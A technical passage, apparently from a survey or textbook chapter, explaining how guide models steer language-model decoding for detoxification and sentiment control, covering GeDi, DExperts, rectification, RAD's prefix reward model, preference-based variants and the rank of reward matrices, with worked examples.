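Suppose the prefix is equally likely under both labels. If "delightful" has a probability of 0.04 under "positive" and 0.01 under "negative", its score is 0.8. If those probabilities are reversed for "dull", its score is 0.2. A guide trained on film reviews might give "cinematic" a probability of 0.1 under both labels, and its score would be 0.5 however common the word is in reviews. The program multiplies each token's base probability by its score raised to a power greater than 1. At a power of 3, the ratio of the probability of "delightful" to that of "dull" increases by a factor of 64.

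Because words common to both labels cancel out, the guide can influence a text's tone without pulling it toward the subject of the guide's training data. Krause and colleagues tested this by having models continue the openings of book chapters. When the class-conditional model wrote the positive continuations itself, raters thought 55% to 61% of them resembled film reviews. When the same model guided GPT-2 XL, only 2% did.

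The formula needs a correction for longer texts. If each of 20 tokens is twice as likely under the wanted label, the whole prefix is about a million times more likely under that label. The score of every next token is then close to 1, so the scores no longer help to choose between tokens. Krause and colleagues therefore average the log-probabilities over the length of the text, which they found more robust. They also remove tokens with low scores before sampling.

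Models trained to predict text tend to classify less accurately than models trained to classify. GeDi's training therefore combines the usual next-token loss with a loss that penalises wrong labels. This improved classification but raised the guide's perplexity, making it a worse language model. GeDi needs labelled texts of both kinds and the same tokenisation as the base model. Its averaging, power and filter are heuristics, so its output no longer follows $P(y \mid a)$. In tests by Liu and colleagues, its text was much less fluent than unguided text.

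### DExperts: adding a difference of logits

In DExperts, Liu and colleagues use two small language models. They fine-tune the expert on text with the wanted attribute and the anti-expert on text with the unwanted one, then combine their logits with the base model's:

$$P_\alpha(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v + \alpha (z_v^+ - z_v^-)}}{\sum_{u \in C} e^{z_u + \alpha (z_u^+ - z_u^-)}}, \qquad v \in C$$

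Here $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the expert and the anti-expert, α sets the steering strength, and $C$ contains the tokens that remain after top-k or nucleus truncation of the base model's probabilities. A negative α reverses the steering, so the same pair of models can make text more positive or more negative.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". A toxic model assigns "her" a higher probability than "his", although neither word is offensive. The following table uses invented logits and α = 2, their setting for detoxification.

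| Next word | Base logit | Expert logit | Anti-expert logit | Combined logit | Base probability | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| his | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| the | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

For "his", the expert's logit exceeds the anti-expert's by 0.5, so the program adds 1. For "her", it subtracts 2. It leaves the logit of "the" unchanged, but the word becomes slightly more likely because "her" loses so much probability.

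Adding the difference of logits amounts to multiplying each base probability by $(P^+/P^-)^\alpha$, where $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities under the two small models. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $P^+/P^-$ is the factor by which the new token changes the odds that the text comes from the wanted collection rather than the unwanted one. The pair can therefore react early to a word like "her" without training on labelled prefixes, because toxic comments use the word more often at such a point.

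GeDi turns the same ratio into a probability, which can't exceed 1, so once a text clearly has the wanted attribute, most tokens score close to 1 and the steering weakens. DExperts steers just as strongly whether or not the text already has the attribute. A token 100 times likelier under the expert than under the anti-expert gains a factor of 10,000 at α = 2, so it is important to remove implausible tokens first. Liu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that combining the models' probabilities directly steers better than turning them into class probabilities.

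The toxicity guides were a pair of language models, one fine-tuned on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic and the other on 1.4 million that none had. A pair fine-tuned on only about 650 comments, which took three minutes on one graphics processor, still reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. The method also worked on a version of GPT-3 whose interface returned only the 100 highest log-probabilities.

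The expert is useful even when the only goal is to avoid unwanted text. It learned from the same kind of comments as the anti-expert, so the features common to all comments cancel. Without an expert, the program can use the base model in its place, which gives the logits $(1+\alpha) z_v - \alpha z_v^-$. In the example these are 2 for "her", 1 for "his" and −1 for "the", and the probability of "her" rises from 0.67 to 0.71. The base model and the anti-expert both give "her" a higher logit than "his" by the same margin, so subtracting one from the other can't remove the gap. Liu and colleagues found that the anti-expert alone still reduced toxicity, but it made the text less fluent and less diverse. It also turned only 4% of continuations of negative prompts positive, so steering away from one tone wasn't enough to reach the opposite one.

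Later methods get the contrast from the base model itself. *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (2024) creates an anti-expert by putting a few trained virtual tokens in front of the text, which makes the base model produce toxic continuations. This avoids storing a second model. *DSCD* (2025) compares next-token probabilities computed from different layers of one model, which requires access to those layers.

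### Rectification: capping the risk of a toxic ending

Rectification puts an upper limit on each token's probability. Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis*, treat detoxification as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is −1 if the finished text is toxic and 0 otherwise. The expected reward $Q(x, v)$ is then minus the probability that a text beginning with $x$ and $v$ will end up toxic. The rule is

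$$P(v \mid x) \le 1 + Q(x, v)$$

A token that leads to toxic text 70% of the time has its probability capped at 0.3. This cap is meant to keep the model out of dead ends, which are prefixes from which a toxic ending is very likely.

A cap affects likely tokens more than unlikely ones. In the example, the cap halves the risky token's probability if the base model gives it 0.6, but changes nothing if the base model gives it 0.2. Bayes' rule would multiply the probability by 0.3 in both cases. Many low-probability insults could therefore pass the cap. Cao and colleagues make the cap stricter with a threshold ε, replacing $1 + Q$ with $(1 + Q - \varepsilon)/(1 - \varepsilon)$. The cap for the token in the example falls to 0.125 at ε = 0.2 and to zero at ε = 0.3, which excludes the token. Stricter caps also raise perplexity.

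The guide learns $Q$ backwards from the ends of texts. The target for the last token is the final reward, and the target for an earlier token is the guide's own estimate for the token that came next in the training text. Cao and colleagues use that token's estimate, whereas a standard method would use the best estimate among all possible next tokens. With a vocabulary of this size, the training texts never show most continuations of a given prefix, and the guide would almost always rate one of them as harmless, so the standard method would make almost every prefix look safe.

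The guide therefore estimates the risk if the text continues as the training texts did. A steered model would avoid some of those continuations, so the cap can be stricter than necessary, just as RAD can be too cautious about a risky phrase. Cao and colleagues prove that such a cautious estimate still satisfies their safety condition, but the proof assumes correct values, which a trained network only approximates.

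They use top-k sampling because a nucleus may contain only a few near-synonyms, and if all of those are risky, the program needs other words to choose from.

### Reading each candidate or scoring the vocabulary at once

The guides make different demands on training data, on access to the base model and on computation:

| Guide | Training data | Needed from the base model | Extra work for each new token |
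|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Labelled texts, or a word list | Weights and gradients | 3 to 10 rounds of forward and backward passes through the base model |
| FUDGE | Labelled texts, cut into prefixes | Top 200 logits | Classifier reads 200 candidates |
| GeDi | Texts with both labels | Next-token probabilities | Two passes through one guide |
| DExperts | One collection of wanted texts and one of unwanted texts | Top logits | One pass through each of two guides |
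| Rectification | Texts marked as toxic or not | Top logits | One pass through one guide |

Troshin and colleagues distinguish guides that read each candidate from guides that score the whole vocabulary after reading only the prefix. FUDGE and RAD read each candidate, while GeDi, DExperts and rectification score the vocabulary. PPLM belongs to neither group, since its classifier never compares candidates. (Troshin and colleagues swap the citations for GeDi and DExperts and describe GeDi as using only the unwanted attribute. The original compares both.)

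A guide that evaluates each candidate token separately can process the prefix and the candidate together through all its layers, but its computation grows with the number of candidates. A guide that scores the whole vocabulary at once avoids this growth. GeDi rescales the probabilities of all tokens, so it can promote a word that the base model ranks fiftieth or five-hundredth. DExperts could do the same, but it first truncates the base model's distribution to keep the text fluent.

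Scoring the vocabulary takes the least compute when the scores don't depend on the prefix. Gehman and colleagues tried this by learning from labelled texts how strongly each token is associated with toxic and non-toxic writing, then adding a fixed boost to the logits of the non-toxic tokens. The token "her" therefore gets the same score after "he grabbed" as after "he thanked".

RAD uses FUDGE's idea of training on prefixes with the label of the finished text. It replaces FUDGE's yes-or-no label with a number between 0 and 1, and its log-probability with a reward multiplied by β. Rectification also learns from how texts end, but it scores all next tokens in one pass. Troshin and colleagues' low-rank reward model combines that single pass with RAD's numerical rewards.

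## Training a reward model to judge unfinished text

RAD's reward model has to score texts that break off after a few words, but people who label comments for toxicity read each comment to the end. Fragments would be hard to label on their own, since "You are an" could begin a compliment or an insult. Deng and Raffel therefore follow FUDGE and give every fragment the label of the full text it came from. Other methods derive a fragment's score from comparisons between whole responses, from what the base model would write next, or from the best text that could still follow.

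### One label for every prefix

Deng and Raffel start from GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and replace its output layer with one that computes a single number. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its output at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. One pass over a training text of $l$ tokens therefore gives $l$ predictions $r_1, \dots, r_l$, one for each prefix. The loss compares all of them with the text's label $\hat r$:

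$$L = \frac{1}{S_l}\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2, \qquad S_l = \frac{l(l+1)}{2}$$

The squared error at token $t$ has weight $t/S_l$, and the weights of a text sum to one. In a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. In a text of 20 tokens, the last ten predictions carry 74% of the weight, so errors near the start, where little of the text is available, add less to the loss.

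The toxicity model and the sentiment model use different data:

| | Toxicity | Sentiment, first stage | Sentiment, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts | About 2 million online comments released by Jigsaw | Amazon Polarity, a set of millions of reviews | SST-2, sentences from film reviews |
| Labels | Any value from 0 to 1 | Positive or negative | Positive or negative |
| Passes over the data | 5 | 5 | 10 |
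| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.000002 |

The batch size was 100 for toxicity and for the first sentiment stage. A comment's toxicity label is the fraction of annotators who found it toxic.

On test comments, the toxicity model reached a squared error of 0.0147, or a typical error of about 0.12. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because about 70% of the comments have a label of exactly 0, so a model that always predicted a low value would also have a small error. It also doesn't measure how accurately the model predicts the differences between candidates, which RAD relies on to choose among them.

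### What the model learns for a prefix

Suppose that two training texts begin with the same three tokens. "You are an idiot" has 4 tokens and a toxicity label of 0.8. "You are an inspiration to everyone in this town" has 9 tokens and a label of 0.1 (counting each word as one token). After "You are an", the model has to make one prediction $r$ for both. The part of the loss that depends on it is

$$\frac{3}{10}(r - 0.8)^2 + \frac{3}{45}(r - 0.1)^2$$

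Setting the derivative to zero gives the weighted mean of the two labels:

$$r = \frac{\frac{3}{10}\cdot 0.8 + \frac{3}{45}\cdot 0.1}{\frac{3}{10} + \frac{3}{45}} \approx 0.67$$

The plain average would be 0.45. One token later the texts differ, and the best predictions become 0.8 for "inspiration" and 0.1 for "idiot". At β = 10, this difference of 0.7 multiplies the odds of "inspiration" against "idiot" by $e^7$, about 1,100.

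In general, the best prediction for a prefix is the mean label of all training texts that begin with it, each weighted by $1/S_l$. The factor $t$ cancels because it is the same for all of these texts. It matters only because a real network can't fit every prefix perfectly, and it gives errors on longer prefixes more weight in the loss.

The prefixes of each text share a total weight of one, so each prefix of a long text counts for less. When a 10-token comment and a 100-token comment share an opening, the short one counts about 92 times as much there. RAD's predictions for early prefixes therefore mostly reflect short comments. If short comments with a given opening are insults more often than long ones, the model will overestimate the risk that the opening leads to an insult.

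This calculation treats the model as a lookup table. Most prefixes of more than a few words occur in only one training text, and a lookup table would return that text's label. A network has to give similar predictions for similar prefixes, so in effect it averages over similar openings. During generation, most candidate tokens create prefixes that never occurred in the training data, so their rewards depend entirely on this generalisation.

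Averaging also deals with labels that seem wrong for a fragment. If "The mayor is a crook" has a label of 0.9, the loss also pushes the prediction for "The mayor" towards 0.9, but harmless comments about the mayor lower it. If nearly all training comments that mention some group insult it, few harmless comments lower the prediction, and the model will treat the group's name as a sign of toxicity.

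### The average follows the training texts

RAD's reward model predicts how online commenters continued a given opening, but GPT-2 may continue it differently. Suppose that 70% of commenters follow "You are an" with an insult but GPT-2 does so only 10% of the time. The prediction will be close to the commenters' rate, so RAD will avoid the phrase more than GPT-2's own behaviour justifies. The training labels also cover whole comments, however long, while the standard toxicity test scores continuations of at most 20 tokens.

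Training requires no text from the base model, so the same reward model can steer many base models, provided they split text into tokens the same way it does. RAD reduced toxicity less on LLaMA than on GPT-2 Large, and Deng and Raffel suspect that the difference in tokenization is the cause. LLaMA has its own vocabulary, so a candidate token may end in the middle of what GPT-2 would treat as a single token. The reward model then receives a sequence of tokens unlike those in its training data, and its score can be inaccurate. They recommend using a small model from the base model's family as the reward model.

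### Preference models on unfinished responses

Many reward models learn from comparisons instead of labels. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual training method assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which a response with reward $r_1$ beats one with reward $r_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. A lead of 1 gives a winning chance of 73%. For a winning response $y^w$ and a losing response $y^l$ to prompt $x$, the loss is

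$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big)$$

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, train a reward model on complete responses and then use it to score incomplete ones. Their decoding rule is almost the same as RAD's, except that their main experiments choose the candidate with the highest combined score instead of sampling. The reward model was trained on 112,000 pairs of chatbot responses and scored the preferred response higher in 74.6% of validation pairs. Steering a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with it raised the average reward by 19.6% over unguided generation. Because the same reward model was used for steering and scoring, the gain partly measures how well the method raised the score it was designed to raise. The average reward fell again when the reward model was weighted too heavily, and Khanov and colleagues suspect that strong steering favours short-term rewards.

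*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the method as a baseline, with 25 candidates per step.

Rashid and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses may give any value to an incomplete one. They write the reward of a response as a sum of one reward per token, and training constrains only the total. If the total for a three-token response is 1, the tokens could have rewards of 0, 0 and 1, or of 5, −9 and 5. The loss would be the same, but the two-token prefix would score 0 in the first case and −4 in the second.

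The theorem shows that the loss allows arbitrary scores for fragments, but not that trained networks give them. A fragment often looks like a short response, so the network may score it sensibly. Rashid and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They cut ten pairs to 25% of their length, ten to 50% and ten to 75%, and left ten whole. Two people then chose the more promising summary in each pair. Leaving out ties, the reward model's ranking matched the human choices 80% of the time on whole summaries, but only 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on the summaries cut to 25%, 50% and 75%, which is no better than chance.

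This evidence is thin, with about ten pairs per length. People may also have been guessing when they saw a quarter of a summary, which could explain the result. The scores for fragments must have contained some information, because steering with them in ARGS raised the average reward of GPT-2 Large's summaries from −0.11 to 1.57 in the same paper, measured by a reward model that wasn't used for steering.

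### Why the theorem doesn't apply to RAD

Rashid and colleagues say that Deng and Raffel, like Khanov and colleagues, proposed training on complete texts only. Elsewhere in the same paper, they correctly describe RAD's loss as a squared error summed over tokens. The proof works only if the loss has no term for unfinished texts. RAD's loss has one for every prefix of every training text, so each of these prefixes has a single best value, the weighted mean derived above. In the extreme case where every unfinished text scores zero, RAD's loss would be very high, because every prefix of a comment labelled 0.8 would add an error.

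They also wrongly describe RAD as copying an existing reward model for complete texts, when Deng and Raffel train on the human labels directly. The other criticism they make, that RAD's rule only approximates the ideal distribution over whole texts, still applies.

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *LLMdoctor*. They argue that some guides must divide a single score for a whole response among its tokens, and may give high rewards to neutral words such as "and" just to reach the right total. This objection doesn't apply to RAD either, because RAD never divides the label. Each prediction is a score for the whole text, so adding "and" should barely change it.

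They instead measure how much each token matters. They prompt the base model once to be helpful and once to be unhelpful, and compare the log-probabilities it gives each token of a response under the two prompts. A token with a large difference gets a reward if the response was preferred and a penalty if it was rejected, and tokens with small differences get zero. A smaller model then learns from these token rewards and guides the base model. The method depends on the two prompts changing the base model's behavior in the way annotators care about.

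### Preferences between prefixes

Rashid and colleagues' own remedy, PARGS, keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but applies it to fragments. For every length $i$, the first $i$ tokens of the winning response should score higher than the first $i$ tokens of the losing one:

$$L_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w_{1:i}) - r(x, y^l_{1:i})\big)$$

As in RAD, each prefix receives the same judgment as its full text, but the two losses lead to different quantities. RAD predicts an average label. Rashid and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, $\sigma$ of the difference between two prefix scores equals the probability that a response beginning with the first prefix is preferred to one beginning with the second.

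For summaries, the researchers took an existing reward model and trained it for one more pass on prefixes. The model, DeBERTa, reads in both directions, so it can't produce a prediction for every prefix in one pass as GPT-2 does. Each prefix is therefore a separate training example, and they used only a random sample of them. The average reward of the steered summaries was 1.64 when the sample had as many prefixes as there were full responses in the data. It rose to 2.32 with 1.5 times as many prefixes and levelled off as more were added.

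Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, point out a weakness in this target. Suppose three responses share opening A, and one is the best possible response while the other two are poor. A fourth response, of middling quality, has opening B. The training data contains three comparisons, in which the best response beats the middling one and the middling one beats each of the poor ones. Opening A wins one comparison out of three, so training makes $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ equal to 1/3, which puts B's reward log 2 above A's. With a reward multiplier of 1, the program then doubles the odds of B against A, even though the best response begins with A.

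Like RAD's tendency to avoid risky phrases, this is a mistake only if the program can still steer towards the best ending after choosing A.

### Expected reward under the base model

The average can also be taken over completions from the model that will write the text. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines the value of a prefix as the expected final reward when the unguided base model finishes the text, and describes two ways to learn this value.

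The first, CD-FUDGE, differs from RAD mainly in training on texts written by the base model instead of by people. The base model writes complete responses, an existing reward model scores them, and the guide learns to predict the final score from every prefix, using squared error and weighting all prefixes equally. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, this training converges to a stationary point of the loss one would use if the true expected rewards were available. The drawback is that the responses need scores, which for toxicity would mean collecting new human labels for GPT-2's output or relying on an automatic classifier.

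The second method, CD-Q, uses the fact that a prefix's value equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

$$V(x) = \sum_v p(v \mid x)\, V(xv)$$

CD-Q trains the guide so that its score for a prefix matches its average score after one more token, weighted by the base model's next-token probabilities. At the end of a text, the guide learns the actual reward. The texts can come from any source, but training needs the base model's probabilities. When the reward was the length of the response, CD-Q's predictions were much less noisy than CD-FUDGE's. CD-FUDGE learns from a single sampled ending, which is a noisy target because the same prefix could have ended in many other ways, whereas CD-Q averages over all next tokens.

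On 1,500 pairs of complete chatbot responses, the original reward model agreed with the annotators 71% of the time and both guides trained from it agreed 63% of the time, so the guides were less accurate even on finished texts. In the same chatbot task, adding the value to the logits at every token improved the responses little. Letting the base model write several blocks of up to 32 tokens and keeping the one with the highest value worked better. Shorter blocks generally gave worse results, as one would expect if the guide's errors matter more when it compares texts that differ by only a few tokens.

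*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) trains its guide toward the same target, also using texts written by the base model. It uses TD(λ), a reinforcement-learning method that trains the guide's estimate for each prefix partly on the final reward and partly on the guide's own estimates for longer prefixes, with λ setting the mixture. During generation, tokens outside the top k stay available and receive the average value of the k candidates.

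The expected reward solves the trade-off only for a single token, although Han and colleagues present it as the solution for whole texts.

They also tested whether training on the base model's own texts helps. GPT-4 preferred value-augmented sampling to FUDGE in about 60% of comparisons of summaries written by a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. FUDGE's classifier was trained on an existing set of labelled summaries, much as RAD's reward model is trained on existing comments. But the two methods used different training signals as well as different texts, so we can't tell from this result which difference mattered.

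Rashid and colleagues objected in 2024 that if the value of an unfinished text depends on the base model, a new base model should in principle require a new guide. Mudgal and colleagues trained a guide on the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 and used it, unchanged, to choose blocks of text from two larger versions. This worked about as well as generating many complete responses and keeping the best. It is a mild test, because models of one family probably continue a text in similar ways, but it suggests that a guide can still work when it averages over text somewhat different from the base model's, as RAD does.

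### The best reachable completion

In their 2025 paper, Rashid and colleagues reject the expected reward as well, arguing that a value used to improve the base model shouldn't depend on how likely that model is to write each response. Suppose that after opening A, the base model is equally likely to write a response with reward 6 or one with reward −6, and that after opening B it always writes a response with reward 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding favours B, even though the best response begins with A.

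Their method, FaRMA, gives each prefix the reward of its best possible completion. Searching all completions is impossible, so they train the guide to satisfy a condition between neighbouring steps:

$$V(x) = \max_v V(xv)$$

FaRMA's training alternates between two losses. The first is the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses. The second uses prefixes of winning responses and penalises the squared difference between a prefix's score and the highest score among its one-token extensions. Finding that highest score requires comparing every token in the vocabulary, which is practical only because FaRMA's reward model scores all next tokens in one pass. With perfect training, every prefix of the best response scores at least as high as any other prefix.

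The exact rule for whole texts lies between the average and the maximum. Its term divided by β is close to the average reward when β is small and approaches the best reward as β grows. For the two openings, the scores are:

| What the score stands for | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Average completion | 0 | 4 |
| Exact rule at β = 0.1 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Exact rule at β = 1 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Best completion | 6 | 4 |

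So the counterexample counts against the average only when steering is strong enough, here when β is above about 0.34. The exact rule also depends on the base model at every finite β, contrary to the claim that a value shouldn't depend on it. A good ending that the base model would almost never write is worth less, because reaching it means moving far from the base model's distribution.

This dependence matters for detoxification. Nearly every harmless opening has some harmless completion, so a best-completion target would give nearly every opening the top score. Suppose GPT-2 turns one opening into an insult 99 times out of 100 and always completes another harmlessly. If the reward is 1 for harmless text and 0 for an insult, and β = 10, the best-completion target scores the two openings equally. The exact rule multiplies the odds in favour of the safe opening by about 100, and the average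 reward multiplies them by about 20,000.

The average is far too cautious by the exact standard, but in this task caution does little harm because there is usually another harmless way to continue. Optimism can do more harm, because the harmless ending may fall outside the top k or the guide may fail to detect the insult at the next step. A best-completion target has a similar problem in sentiment control. Almost any unfinished sentence could still end positively, so the guide would give candidate words similar scores until the end was near.

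The maximum is also hard to estimate. If 50,000 tokens have the same true value and the guide's estimates have independent errors of about 0.1, the highest estimate will be roughly 0.4 too high. Training then passes that error back to earlier prefixes. For this reason, Cao and colleagues avoided the maximum in their rectification method. FaRMA's second loss uses no human judgements, so only the first loss, on complete responses, can correct such errors.

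### How the targets compare in practice

In their two papers, Rashid and colleagues tested several of these targets on summaries of Reddit posts. Each number is the average reward that a separate reward model gave to 100 summaries, with a standard error between 0.15 and 0.33. The columns are not comparable because they use different base models.

| Method | Target for a prefix | GPT-2 Large (2024 paper) | Llama 3.2 1B (2025 paper) |
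|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | None | −0.11 | 0.98 |
| Controlled decoding | Expected reward under the base model | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| ARGS | None (trained on complete responses) | 1.57 | 1.46 |
| PARGS | Chance of winning a comparison | 2.36 | 1.56 |
| FaRMA | Best completion | Not tested | 2.05 |

FaRMA's lead fits the argument behind it, although its guide also differs from the others in architecture. Surprisingly, ARGS did better than controlled decoding with both base models, even though its scores for fragments have no theoretical basis. A sound target evidently doesn't help much if the guide learns it poorly, and Mudgal and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that this can happen. The team that ran these tests also designed PARGS and FaRMA, and the tests included neither RAD nor its two tasks.

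## The reward matrix and its rank

The reward matrix contains every reward that a guide might have to predict. It has a row for each prefix and a column for each token in the vocabulary, and each cell holds the reward for continuing that prefix with that token. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) used this matrix to find out whether RAD's guide is more flexible than it needs to be, in *Efficient Controlled Language Generation with Low-Rank Autoregressive Reward Models*, the first version of their paper. The original guide, which they later named RAD-V, processes the prefix together with each candidate token and can produce almost any values in the matrix. Their own guide, RAD-Q, needs less computation because it processes the prefix once and scores all tokens together, but it can only produce matrices of limited rank. They published the final version of the paper in *Transactions on Machine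 Learning Research* in 2025.

### A table from four comments

Suppose the training data consists of four comments with toxicity labels: "you are kind" (0), "you are stupid" (0.9), "they are stupid" (0.7) and "they are late" (0.1). Each token of a comment contributes the comment's label to one cell, in the token's own column and in the row for the text before it. Where several comments contribute to the same cell, the cell holds their average. (RAD's loss weights this average by text length, but these comments are equally long.)

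| Prefix | you | they | are | kind | stupid | late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.45 | 0.40 | | | | |
| you | | | 0.45 | | | |
| they | | | 0.40 | | | |
| you are | | | | 0 | 0.90 | |
| they are | | | | | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Only 8 of the 30 cells have a value. The rest are unknown, not zero. The phrase "you are late" doesn't appear in this small corpus, but a base model may well propose it, and the guide then has to produce a reward.

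The real table is far emptier. Most prefixes of more than a few words occur in only one training comment, so most rows have a single known cell and about 50,000 unknown ones, one for each other token in GPT-2's vocabulary.

### Rank

The rank of a table is the smallest number of patterns that can be scaled and added to produce all its rows. In a table of rank 1, every row is a multiple of one pattern. If the rewards for "kind", "late" and "stupid" are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 after one prefix and 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4 after another, the second row is half the first. A third row of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 isn't a multiple of that pattern, so adding it raises the rank to 2. A fourth row of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 is the sum of the first and third, so the rank stays at 2.

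A table has rank $r$ or lower exactly when one can write every cell as a sum of $r$ products:

$$R_{x,v} = a_{x,1}\, b_{1,v} + \dots + a_{x,r}\, b_{r,v}$$

The $b$ values are the patterns, and the $a$ values are the amounts of each pattern in the row for prefix $x$. A rank-10 table with 1,000 prefixes and 50,000 tokens has 50 million cells, but its $a$ and $b$ values total only 510,000 numbers.

To compute a reward, RAD-Q's network turns the prefix into $d$ numbers, multiplies them by $d$ numbers that belong to the token, and adds up the products. In a guide built from GPT-2 Small, $d$ (the width of the network) is 768, so the rank of its reward matrix can't exceed 768. RAD-V has no such limit, because the candidate token passes through all the network's layers along with the prefix.

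### Filling in the empty cells

Matrix completion means finding the lowest-rank full table that agrees with the known cells. *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard* (Gillis and Glineur, 2010) mentions recommender systems as a common use. There the rows are viewers, the columns are films, and most ratings are missing. If each viewer's taste is a mix of a few patterns, the ratings they have given determine that mix and so predict the missing ones.

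Troshin and colleagues apply the same idea to rewards. The minimal rank of an incomplete table is the lowest rank of any full table that agrees with its known cells. For the four comments it is 1, so every row of the completed table can be a multiple of one pattern, such as 0.45 for "you", 0.40 for "they", 0.45 for "are", 0 for "kind", 0.90 for "stupid" and 0.13 for "late". The first, second and fourth rows equal this pattern, the row for "they" is 0.89 times the pattern, and the row for "they are" is 0.78 times the pattern. The completed table gives "late" a reward of 0.13 after "you are". This is higher than its reward after "they are" by the same proportion as the label for "stupid".

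One more comment can raise the minimal rank. If someone sarcastically writes "they are kind" and the comment gets a label of 0.3, "kind" has a value of 0 in one row and 0.3 in the other, while "stupid" is well above zero in both. Neither row can be a multiple of the other, so the minimal rank is now 2.

Finding the minimal rank of a large table with missing cells is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. For a full table, singular value decomposition, a standard method, quickly finds the best approximation of any chosen rank. Gillis and Glineur proved that with missing cells, even the best rank-1 approximation is NP-hard to find. Matrix completion programs therefore look for a good fit, and the error they report is an upper bound on the lowest error possible at the given rank.

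### When one pattern is enough

Troshin and colleagues identify two kinds of table with a minimal rank of 1. In the first, every row has only one known cell:

| Prefix | kind | stupid | late |
|---|---|---|---|
| what a | ? | 0.8 | ? |
| how very | 0.1 | ? | ? |
| never | ? | ? | 0.3 |

Copying each known value across its row fills the three rows with 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. Every row is then a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so the matrix has rank 1. The same method works for any number of rows and any labels.

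In the second kind, each token has the same reward after every prefix:

| Prefix | kind | stupid | late |
|---|---|---|---|
| you are | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| they are | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| what a | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

All rows are identical, so again one pattern is enough. The fixed boost that Gehman and colleagues gave to non-toxic tokens has this form. A rank of 1 also allows the strength of the pattern to vary from row to row. The guide could penalise insults strongly after "you are" and weakly after a quotation mark, but it would have to rank the insults in the same order in both cases.

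### When every row adds a pattern

In other tables, sparse data still forces a high rank. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a rule about which last names may follow which first names. In the version below, with invented names, 1 marks an allowed pair, 0 a forbidden pair and a question mark a pair that never occurs in the training data:

| First name | Lee | Moss | Nair |
|---|---|---|---|
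| Ada | 1 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rank is 3 whatever values replace the question marks. Suppose that a weighted sum of the rows is zero in every column. Only Ada's row is nonzero in the first column, so its weight must be zero. Of the other two rows, only Ben's is nonzero in the second column, so its weight must also be zero. Cleo's row is nonzero in the third column, so its weight must be zero too. Therefore, no row is a weighted sum of the others.

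With 1,024 names in the same pattern, the minimal rank is 1,024, so a guide with a width of 768 can't fit the table exactly. The table is hard to fit because each first name has its own rule, and no last name is good or bad in itself. Because such tables exist, Troshin and colleagues caution against choosing a low-rank guide indiscriminately.

The proof covers only an exact fit, however. Troshin and colleagues also define a version of minimal rank with a tolerated error on the known cells, and a small tolerance can change the answer completely. Gillis and Glineur analyse the smallest table of this type, which has just the first two rows and columns. Filling it in as follows gives a table of rank 1, since Ada's row is 100 times Ben's:

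| First name | Lee | Moss |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 100 |
| Ben | 0.01 | 1 |

The only error in a known cell is the 0.01, which should be 0. Replacing 100 with 1,000 reduces the error to 0.001. No rank-1 table fits the known cells exactly, but the error approaches 0 as the unknown cell grows without limit.

The method extends to any number of names if each step to the right multiplies the reward by 100 and each step down divides it by 100. Any tolerance above zero therefore brings the minimal rank down to 1, but with 20 names the largest cell holds $10^{38}$, near the limit of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Such a table would also be useless for steering, because with a reward of 100 for "Ada Moss", which is not in the data, the program would pick "Moss" almost every time it was a candidate. A tolerance is only meaningful for steering if the unknown cells also stay within a sensible range.

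### How well low-rank tables fit the training data

Troshin and colleagues built the incomplete tables for the Jigsaw comments and the Amazon reviews and completed them at several ranks. The errors are mean squared errors on the known cells:

| Rank | Jigsaw (toxicity) | Amazon (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero in every cell) | $4.6 \times 10^{-2}$ | $4.9 \times 10^{-1}$ |
| 255 | $3.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
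| 511 | $7.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $9.7 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 767 | $4.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |

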